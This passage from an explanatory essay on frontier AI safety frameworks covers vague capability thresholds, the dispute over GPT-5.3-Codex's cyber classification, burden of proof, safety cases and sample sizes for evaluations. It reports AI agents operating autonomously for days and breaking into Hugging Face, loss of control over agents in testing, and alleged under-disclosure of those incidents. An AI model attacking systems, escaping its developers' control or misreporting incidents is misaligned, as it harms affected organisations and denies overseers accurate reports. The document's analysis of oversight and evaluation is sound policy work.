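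Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit also makes later weakening visible. Without a limit, a company decides how much risk is acceptable through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have little to compare those safeguards with.

A fixed threshold doesn't remove the pressure on the decision, though, and can shift it to the measurement. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, as saying that an earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

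Loose wording can also undo much of the benefit. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later added that it had carried out further safety evaluations. If the framework had required new tests after any gain of ten points on a named benchmark, the scores would have shown whether they were required.

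If a fixed threshold turns out to be wrong, the developer should change it for the next model, publish the reason, and apply the old threshold to the model it has already tested.

### Two readings of "High"

Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

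This describes a sensible concern, but the wording is too vague for a test to decide whether a model meets it. A bottleneck for a teenager may not be one for an intelligence service. "Reasonably hardened" could mean a company with up-to-date software or one with a security team on duty all night. "Automating" could mean succeeding every time or once in a hundred attempts. "Existing" is unclear without a date. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, but the cyber threshold gives no year.

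A testable threshold has to specify the actor, the targets, the tools, the success rate and the comparison group. The Frontier Governance Framework specifies only the actor, by referring to help for "small organizations". The table shows two ways to fill in the rest, using invented cut-offs and real results from the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, including tests that the security lab Irregular ran for OpenAI.

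| Element | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A small criminal group that can retry as often as it likes | A small criminal group that has to carry out a long plan under constraints |
| Targets | OpenAI's emulated networks, without defenders who respond | Irregular's realistic multi-stage scenarios and its vulnerability-research challenges |
| Tools | A command line and standard attack software | The same |
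| Success rate | At least one success in 16 attempts, on at least 75% of the networks | At least 10% of the scenarios, or a better result than the comparison group on vulnerability research |
| Comparison group | The same group without AI, which A assumes would rarely succeed | The same group with a GPT-5.2 model, which OpenAI had judged to be below High |
| Result | 80% of the networks (12 of 15) | No scenarios solved; 72% on vulnerability research, against 75% and 80% for two GPT-5.2 models |
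| Verdict | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |

Both specifications are fair readings of the threshold. A rests on the word "scaling", since a group that can attack thousands of weak targets doesn't need to beat a strong one. B rests on "reasonably hardened" and compares the new model with what criminals could already use. B has its own weakness, because Irregular ran the older models with different software, which may explain some of the difference in vulnerability research.

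OpenAI's definition also joins two routes with "or", so testers can rule a model in by showing either one but must exclude both to rule it out. A version of B that used only the multi-stage scenarios would have left half of the definition untested.

Even specification A depends on which networks the testers include. Four of the fifteen scenarios were new in this round. GPT-5.3-Codex passed two of those four (50%) and ten of the eleven older ones (91%), so it would meet a 75% cut-off on the older scenarios but not on the new ones. A specification should therefore fix the list of tasks, or at least a rule for choosing them, along with the percentage.

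### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model with that classification. According to the system card, OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the cut-offs on all three tests. Treating a model as above a threshold for this reason is called a precautionary classification. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a stronger claim on X, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'", as Fortune (2026) reported.

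For a High model, the framework requires tighter security, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. OpenAI described extensive protections against misuse. For internal use, it had a monitoring system that reviewed the model's activity after the fact, but it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report the framework describes.

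Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were needed only when a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

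The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the Preparedness Framework's table of thresholds, which has one column for risks and another for safeguards. It is in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model able to bypass its controls could undermine the company's management of every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment but doesn't mention autonomy.

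The framework's plain layout better supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading is plausible, because a safeguard against a risk that needs autonomy has little purpose when the model lacks autonomy. A separate table also gives it some support, since it lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category. But the framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a company can make to show that it has protected itself against a misaligned model. That suggests OpenAI should have made its argument about autonomy in a safeguards report, with evidence for the Safety Advisory Group to review, rather than using it as a reason not to write one.

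Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. A company spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate" such autonomy in proxy evaluations and that internal experts had confirmed the finding. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench.

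But elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This evidence makes the negative finding less certain, though it doesn't prove that the model could run an attack by itself from beginning to end. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

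OpenAI therefore treated hacking ability as present because its tests could not exclude it, but treated autonomy as absent because its much weaker tests had not shown it. There may be good reasons for the difference, but the framework didn't specify them in advance, and treating autonomy as absent spared the company the extra safeguards. OpenAI reported in July that its deployment evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour in an internal model built for long autonomous work, which is further reason to doubt that tests designed for shorter tasks can exclude such problems.

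Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He said OpenAI should have either admitted that it hadn't followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. According to Gallagher, the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also concluded that the language was clear. The objection about timing holds on either reading, because OpenAI published its clarification in the same document as the test results for the model that benefited from it.

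By early December, no ruling or penalty on the February allegation was publicly known. The attorney general's office had told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If a court took up the allegation, it would first have to establish which document bound OpenAI. The company designates the undated Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. If that was already so in February, violating the Preparedness Framework would not by itself have violated the law's requirement that a company follow its framework, although the ban on misleading statements could still have applied.

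The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the attacking models "clearly" had long-range autonomy. They had reportedly operated independently for days. Because they were newer models, the attack doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but the excuse no longer holds for the later models.

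The state's formal investigation concerns that attack. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena in September, and the state sued in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own policies. A court may therefore rule on whether OpenAI kept its promises without deciding what "in conjunction with" meant.

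OpenAI had promised in the system card to make the wording more explicit. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader revision of the framework. The announcement followed early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached Critical, the level above High.

### What outside assessments have found

OpenAI's framework is not unusually vague. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

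Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, and most companies reserved discretion over major steps with phrases such as "may consider". The group concluded that outsiders would often be unable to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a good example of this problem.

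The percentages deserve some caution because the criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on the assessment, and the graders acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. The graders also assessed whether the documents contained commitments, and companies' practices may differ from what they write, so a low score is better evidence that a document is vague than that a company is dangerous.

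Stein-Perlman examined the next stage, the evaluation reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic explain why their models are below a threshold. His complaint in 2025 was that they reported results, often strong ones, and then asserted a conclusion without explaining how one led to the other or which result would have changed it:

- OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of the High threshold, without explaining why they had not crossed it.
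- Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It reported six multiple-choice tests and gave no human scores for comparison.
- Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its biology tests on Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests the conclusion depended on.

Stein-Perlman argued that readers couldn't check the conclusions. He didn't claim that all of them were wrong, and he thought Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety.

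The companies have a reason not to let a score decide, since a rigid cut-off on a flawed test would lead to confident but wrong conclusions. OpenAI's framework bases the determination on all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a committee that uses judgement can still write down beforehand which results would change its mind.

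The GPT-5.3-Codex card is a partial improvement on the 2025 reports. In cybersecurity, OpenAI names the skills that matter, matches each with a test, lists the tests' weaknesses and explains how it combines the results. A model that misses any of the three cut-offs is below High, and one that meets all three might be High. In biology, one test has an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts.

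The complaint still applies to other parts. OpenAI writes that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to be High, but doesn't state what score would have been enough. On CVE-Bench, its test of consistency, the older model scored 87% and the new one 90%. If the rating depended on that test, the cut-off fell between two scores only about three percentage points apart. If it depended on the larger rise on the Cyber Range, from 53% to 80%, the conclusion is better supported. With a stated cut-off, readers could tell which test the rating depended on.

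For AI self-improvement, OpenAI concludes that it can "rule out" High, which it defines in the card as matching a strong mid-career research engineer. It relies on two tests, one of which has only 20 problems, and mainly notes that the model did about as well as its predecessors or slightly worse. This supports the claim that little had changed since the last model. To support the claim that the model was below the threshold, OpenAI would have to say how many of the 20 problems such an engineer could solve, and how many the model would have had to solve for OpenAI to conclude the opposite.

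## Settle who has to prove what before testing starts

Even with a well-written threshold, the evidence may not show which side of it a model is on. If the threshold is a true success rate of 15%, for example, three solved tasks out of forty aren't enough to show whether the model reaches it. The decision then depends on who has to prove what. If somebody has to prove that the model is dangerous before extra safeguards apply, the company can release it without them, but if the company has to prove that the model is safe enough without them, it must add them.

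The side that loses when the evidence is inconclusive bears the burden of proof. The developer and whoever will judge its decision should agree which side bears it before testing starts, because once the results are in, everyone will know which answer suits them.

### The same score under two defaults

Statisticians assign the burden of proof by choosing a default hypothesis, called the null hypothesis. They reject it only if data like those observed would be unlikely if it were true, conventionally with a chance of 5% or less.

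Suppose the default is that the model is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 15% would solve ten or more of the forty tasks about 7% of the time, and eleven or more about 3% of the time. The model must therefore solve at least eleven tasks for the testers to reject the default and require the safeguards.

Now suppose the default is that the model has reached the threshold. The same model would solve three or fewer tasks about 13% of the time, and two or fewer just under 5% of the time, so the company needs a score of two or less to avoid the safeguards.

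| Tasks solved | If someone must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Release without extra safeguards | Release without extra safeguards |
| 3 to 10 | Release without extra safeguards | Add the safeguards |
| 11 to 40 | Add the safeguards | Add the safeguards |

For any score from three to ten, the choice of default decides the outcome.

The 5% limit applies to only one kind of error, and which one depends on who has to prove what. If someone must prove danger, the limit keeps false positives rare, but false negatives can be very common. A model with a true rate of 20%, clearly above the threshold, would score eleven or more in only 16% of runs, so the test would miss it in the other 84%. If the developer must prove safety, the limit keeps false negatives rare, but false positives become more common. A model with a true rate of 10%, which doesn't need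 the safeguards, would get them in 78% of runs.

Neither default is neutral. A company that releases a model because it found no evidence of danger has chosen to presume the model is safe until shown to be dangerous. OpenAI took this approach to GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy, but presumed its hacking ability was dangerous until shown to be safe.

The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer will do. If others must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from a small test, because weak evidence leaves the model presumed safe. Requiring the developer to prove safety gives it a reason to pay for a larger test, but no reason to try hard to elicit the model's capabilities. A clumsy prompt lowers the score, and the developer wants a low score wherever the burden lies. Someone therefore still has to check how hard the developer tried to get the model to succeed.

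### What each mistake costs

The 5% convention takes no account of how bad each error would be. A decision-maker can do better by weighing the two costs.

Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, given everything known about it. Let C_false be the cost of applying safeguards to a model that doesn't need them, and C_miss the extra harm from leaving them off a model that does. Applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the money is wasted only if the capability is absent. Leaving them off has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The safeguards are worth applying when

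p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a capability is 50 times as bad as adding a needless safeguard, the safeguard is justified once the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%.

C_miss includes only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented. If they would stop only half of the attacks, C_miss falls from 50 to 25 and the cut-off rises to about 4%, which makes weak safeguards harder to justify.

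The test score doesn't supply p by itself. The 13% above is the chance of a low score if the model is at the threshold, which is different from the chance that the model is at the threshold given a low score. To get from one to the other, the committee needs an estimate from before the test. Suppose it thought there was a 20% chance that the model's true rate was 15% and an 80% chance that it was 5%. (Real beliefs would be spread over many values, but two are enough to show the method.) A model with the higher rate solves exactly three tasks 8.2% of the time, and one with the lower rate does so 18.5% of the time. The probability that the model has the capability is then

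(0.20 × 0.082) / (0.20 × 0.082 + 0.80 × 0.185) ≈ 10%.

The test has halved the committee's estimate to 10%, but that is still above the 2% cut-off, so the committee should apply the safeguards. If the model had solved only one task, the estimate would have dropped to about 1% and the committee could have skipped the safeguards.

People disagree about the harms at least as much as about the probability, partly because the harms fall on different people. The company loses sales when it holds a model back, while a hospital's patients suffer if someone uses the model to shut down the hospital's network. Estimates of the harm from a needless safeguard also vary with what they include. A narrow estimate covers engineering and lost revenue, and a wider one adds the refusal of a security researcher's legitimate request and the lead that a delay gives a rival. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals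 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The harm from a miss is even harder to estimate, because it depends mostly on rare disasters. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, on fears about AI: "this is becoming a panic". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, relay reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Someone who shared Sacks's view might say that a miss is 5 times as bad as a needless safeguard, which gives a cut-off of 17%. A worried employee might say 1,000 times, which gives 0.1%. Given the committee's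 estimate of 10%, the first person would release the model without safeguards and the second would not, even though they agree about the test.

The formula can't settle that disagreement. It does let a committee fix its cost ratio before the run, along with its threshold.

### Who bears the burden in Europe and California

In the EU, the developer must justify that the risk from its model is acceptable, so an inconclusive result counts against the developer. The recitals (introductory principles) in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also invoke the precautionary principle, "particularly" for risks where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. In its common form, the principle holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. A stronger form forbids an activity until whoever proposes it has shown that it is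 safe.

The Code's recital applies the principle only to the point that companies should take trends in adoption and research into account when they identify risks, which is much weaker than the stronger form. Another recital requires scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk. The burden of proof comes mainly from the detailed measures, which also require a company to estimate when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far, and to state its assumptions and uncertainties. The burden also covers the choice of method. Companies will often need state-of-the-art measures unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk, so a developer that prefers a less advanced test has to show that it is good enough.

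The burden of proof shifts to the European Commission when it wants to fine a company, because it must then establish an infringement. The procedure it adopted in July requires it to give the company the documents cited in its preliminary findings, with business secrets removed, and to close the case if it finds no grounds for a decision. It can reopen a closed case if the decision to close it was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's risks change significantly.

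These two burdens are more compatible than they may seem. The Commission could try to prove from documents that the company's assessment was missing or inadequate. That is much easier than proving that a model could shut down a hospital, which the Commission probably wouldn't have to do. The lower standard of proof for interim measures follows the same logic as the cost formula, since the threat of serious damage justifies acting on weaker evidence.

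California never requires a developer to convince the state that a model is safe. Instead, the state has to prove that the company broke the law, as it must in its suit against OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the civil complaint in San Francisco on 16 November, with claims under two laws, over the July attack in which about 700 AI agents spent some two and a half days breaking into Hugging Face.

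The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To show deception, the state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it was doing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. This gap matters more to the claim than the number of incidents, because a company that had disclosed all of them would look less deceptive, even if it also looked less careful.

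The public nuisance claim concerns interference with rights that a community shares, so the state has to connect OpenAI's conduct to a threat to the public. Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, putting critical infrastructure at risk (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability matters because it is hard to blame a company for failing to prevent something it had no reason to expect. The state may find it harder to show large-scale harm. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, which is a real breach but much less serious than a power cut.

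OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the problem is that widespread, it may help OpenAI argue that it behaved no worse than its peers, but it also makes it harder to claim that nobody could have seen the attack coming.

The state wants court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of related profits, and $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total penalty will depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

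None of this requires the state to prove that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because the state can point to an attack that took place. If Bonta had sued in June with a handful of inconclusive test scores, he would have had much less to show a judge. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. This 50% cut-off treats wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad. It makes sense for preventing accidents only if missing a capability is no worse than requiring an unnecessary safeguard, though it may be a fair way to decide who pays after an accident.

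### Should developers have to prove safety?

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. If the state's figures are right, the public had heard of only about a third of the incidents known to OpenAI. A party that needs the other side's files to prove its case will often lose even when it is right. A government can demand the files without reversing the burden of proof, as California did with its subpoena. But California did so after the attack, and no regulator has the staff to investigate every model in that depth before release.

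Developers also profit from a release, while other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. A company that may release a model whenever the evidence is unclear has little reason to clarify it. Opponents of a strict rule answer that the public benefits from new models too, so the rule takes those benefits from people who never agreed to give them up. That is a good reason to count lost benefits among the harms of a needless safeguard, but a weak reason for the public to pay for the tests.

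Drug approval is the usual precedent. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could normally start selling after 60 days if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected. In 1962 Congress barred the sale of new drugs until the FDA approved them, and also required manufacturers to show that the drugs worked. Both laws required the manufacturer to produce the evidence, but they differed on what happened if the FDA did nothing.

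The comparison with drug approval suggests that sellers can bear the burden of proof without their industry collapsing, but it is less helpful on how to meet that burden. A drug has a stated use and a known dose, and a trial can measure its side effects in patients. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, its worst effects depend on what attackers choose to do, and nobody can ethically run a trial of real attacks. Drug approval also shows that the burden can lead to deaths as well as expense, because patients may die while they wait for a useful medicine.

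A law that demanded proof of zero risk would ban every model, because nobody can fully prove a negative. However many prompts have failed, another one might work. This is the most common objection in principle to putting the burden of proof on sellers, but regulators who do so rarely demand proof of zero risk. In 2008 the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to show that any increase in the risk of heart attacks and similar events was smaller than a stated margin. For approval, the 95% confidence interval had to rule out an increase of 80% or more. A safety framework can set the same kind of rule for a model's test score. Such a rule accounts for chance but not for weak elicitation, so the objection still partly holds.

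Proving safety takes time, and delay does harm too, partly because of competition. A company that waits six weeks alone falls behind its rivals, but if they all have to wait, it keeps its place and the main loss is to users, who get the model later. A rule that applies to everyone therefore hurts each company less than a voluntary delay of the same length. But it doesn't bind rivals in countries without such a rule, so arguments about delay often become arguments about China.

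### Safety cases

If a developer has to prove safety, it needs a way to present its case. Other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring them from offshore oil and gas operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The EU Code's Model Report works similarly.

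The author of a safety case starts with a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. For the running example, the main claim might be that releasing the model without extra safeguards will not noticeably help anyone attack a hospital. It could rest on four smaller ones:

- The model's true success rate on tasks like these is below 15%.
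- The testers got the model to show its full ability.
- A model that fails at small programs would also fail against a real network.
- Nothing that users could add after release, such as a better debugger, would change the result.

A reviewer can now see where the argument is weak. The score of 3 out of 40 only partly supports the first claim, and the one-hour time limit makes the second doubtful. The third is plausible but needs evidence, and the fourth could become false within weeks of release.

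Breaking up the argument also shows how confident the developer must be in each claim. If the four claims are independent and the developer is 95% sure of each, it can be only 81% sure that all of them hold. To be 98% sure, it would need about 99.5% confidence in each. If any claim is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, so a developer who bears the burden of proof hasn't met it, even if the model is in fact safe.

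A developer that can't show that its model lacks a capability can accept that the model may have it and present evidence that its safeguards would stop misuse, for instance that skilled attackers spent weeks failing to get past them. This argument can work even if the capability test is inconclusive, and it may be the only one left for very capable models.

Safety cases are prone to bias because the people who write them usually want a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the safety case full of errors and concluded that the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case for an AI model needs a reviewer with the access, time and authority to reject it, or it may become a long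 document that nobody tried to refute.

### Amodei's proposal and its critics

At the end of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would give such a reviewer legal authority. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could block releases, internal use and even training if these "present an unacceptable risk to the public". It would have to follow a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

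On that wording, the government would seem to bear the burden, since it would have to find that the risk was unacceptable. But according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei also wants an agency to stop models that reach capability thresholds without matching safety and security. The agency would then have to show only that a model had reached the threshold, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Parekh calls the combination close to a licence to train, because the agency could act without an imminent danger.

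A bill would have to choose between these readings, which is especially hard for training. Before a training run there is no model to test, so the evidence will consist of forecasts from earlier and smaller models and will nearly always be inconclusive. The bill would also have to specify what happens if the agency hasn't decided by the time the company wants to start. Congress answered that question in opposite ways for drugs in 1938 and 1962.

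OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. According to VandeHei and Allen, the proposal calls for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. That puts the burden of proof on developers. But Parekh notes that OpenAI specifies no government role or enforcement, so it is unclear who would decide that a lab had failed.

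Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. VandeHei and Allen quote him as describing the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", which would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A full assessment that cost $5 million would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million a year and 0.01% at one earning $50 billion.

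The usual way to spare small developers this burden is to exempt them, as California and New York do with their revenue thresholds. Amodei's proposal is also about frontier models rather than custom business tools. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A legislator can't fully protect small companies from the burden and also apply it to every dangerous model. Sacks has also said that developers are responsible for ensuring their technology is safe, so his disagreement with Amodei is more about whether developers should have to prove that to anyone than about who should make models safe.

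*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had raised a related concern in September about Amodei's earlier essay. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. An interested party can still make a good proposal, and Stanton quotes Amodei himself as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's concern is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the thresholds and the standard of proof.

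Other critics think the proposal asks too little of developers. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls it a step in the right direction. But the group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He believes companies can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under that rule, development continues until someone convinces Anthropic it is too dangerous, whereas Lifland's group would have it stop until someone shows it is safe, unless China proves determined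 to race ahead regardless.

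## Choose how many trials to run and state the uncertainty

Whichever side bears the burden of proof needs a test large enough to meet it. With a 15% threshold, forty tasks are enough only if the model does very badly or very well. The developer could have calculated this before writing any programs.

### What three out of forty can support

The 7.5% success rate is an estimate of the model's true rate, the rate it would show over an endless supply of similar tasks. A confidence interval collects the true rates that fit the score reasonably well. A good method for small tests is the Wilson interval, which the American statistician Edwin Wilson described in 1927. It keeps a candidate rate p if the gap between p and the observed rate is no bigger than chance would usually produce:

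|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks. In a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations (a measure of spread) of the centre.

For p = 15%, the gap is 7.5 percentage points. With 40 tasks, the right-hand side is 11.1 points, so 15% stays in the interval, which runs from 2.6% to 19.9%. If the model had solved 30 of 400 tasks, the observed rate would be the same, but the right-hand side would shrink to 3.5 points and the interval would run from 5.3% to 10.5%, which would put the model below the threshold.

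Ten times as many tasks made the interval only about three times narrower, because n sits under a square root. Precision gets expensive quickly.

Many evaluation reports use a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, used experimental design theory to show researchers how to put error bars on benchmark scores. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accepted the CLT method for benchmarks with thousands of questions but showed that it usually makes error bars far too small on small, specialised ones.

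The running example has this problem. The simple formula puts the observed rate under the square root instead of p. For three successes in forty tasks, it gives a range of −0.7% to 15.7%, although a success rate can't be negative. For two successes, its upper end is 11.8%, so the developer would declare the model below the threshold, even though the Wilson interval extends to 16.5%. For zero successes, the range is 0% to 0%, which would mean that forty failures leave no uncertainty about the rate.

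Bowyer and colleagues recommend several alternatives, including Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior (an estimate made before the test). If the prior treats every success rate as equally likely, three successes in forty trials give a range of 2.7% to 19.9%, almost the same as Wilson's. Choosing between these two sound methods makes little difference here, but using an unsound method can change the pass-fail result.

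### Above, below or unresolved

Comparing the interval with the threshold gives one of three results. The model is below the threshold if the whole interval is below it, and above the threshold if the whole interval is above it. If the interval contains the threshold, the result is unresolved. The results below use a 15% threshold and a 95% Wilson interval.

| Verdict | Tasks solved out of 40 | Tasks solved out of 400 |
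|---|---|---|
| Below | 0 to 1 | 0 to 46 |
| Unresolved | 2 to 10 | 47 to 73 |
| Above | 11 to 40 | 74 to 400 |

A score of two passed the earlier test, in which the developer had to prove safety, but it is inconclusive here because the earlier test allowed a 5% chance of error on one side, while a 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end. Either convention is defensible, but the framework has to state which one applies. Otherwise, a developer with a score of two can choose the convention that gives the result it prefers.

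"Unresolved" describes the test and not the model, which is on one side of the threshold or the other. The developer can estimate in advance how likely it is to end up there. If the model's true rate is 7.5%, a run of forty tasks will give a verdict of "below" only about 19% of the time, and nearly all the other runs will be unresolved. To have an 80% chance of "below", the developer needs roughly

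n = [(1.96 × √(t(1 − t)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (t − p)]²

tasks, where t is the threshold and p is the model's true rate. The 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance.

| True success rate | Tasks needed for an 80% chance of "below 15%" |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 80 |
| 7.5% | about 150 |
| 10% | about 360 |
| 12% | about 1,050 |
| 14% | about 9,800 |

Showing that a model is one point below a line would require writing 9,800 small programs, which no developer will do. A developer whose model is close to the threshold should expect and plan for an unresolved result. For a model nearer 7.5%, 150 tasks is a realistic number, especially since the separate pool of tuning tasks doesn't have to grow in proportion.

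Testing in batches and stopping as soon as the interval clears the threshold makes errors more common, because each look at the data is another chance for a misleading result. With five equal batches, a model whose true rate is exactly 15% gets a verdict of "below" at some point about 7% of the time, instead of 2.5% with a single look. Some statistical methods allow for repeated looks by requiring stronger evidence at each one, but the tester has to choose the schedule beforehand.

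### When the model solves nothing

Suppose the model had failed all forty tasks. If its true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For forty tasks this is 7.2%. An approximation is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

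Forty trials without a success therefore rule out a true success rate of 15%, though nineteen would have been enough. They don't rule out 5%, and for some behaviours, such as giving usable instructions for a nerve agent, even 1% is far too high. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299 trials without a success, 0.1% takes 2,995, and one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

Even a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a success. If one success occurs, the tester needs 473 trials in total to exclude a rate of 1%, so a sensible plan allows for the extra trials.

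Companies have reason to care about much rarer events, because a model that answers a million requests a day will show a one-in-10,000 behaviour about a hundred times a day. Researchers have looked for ways to learn about such behaviours without running tens of thousands of trials:

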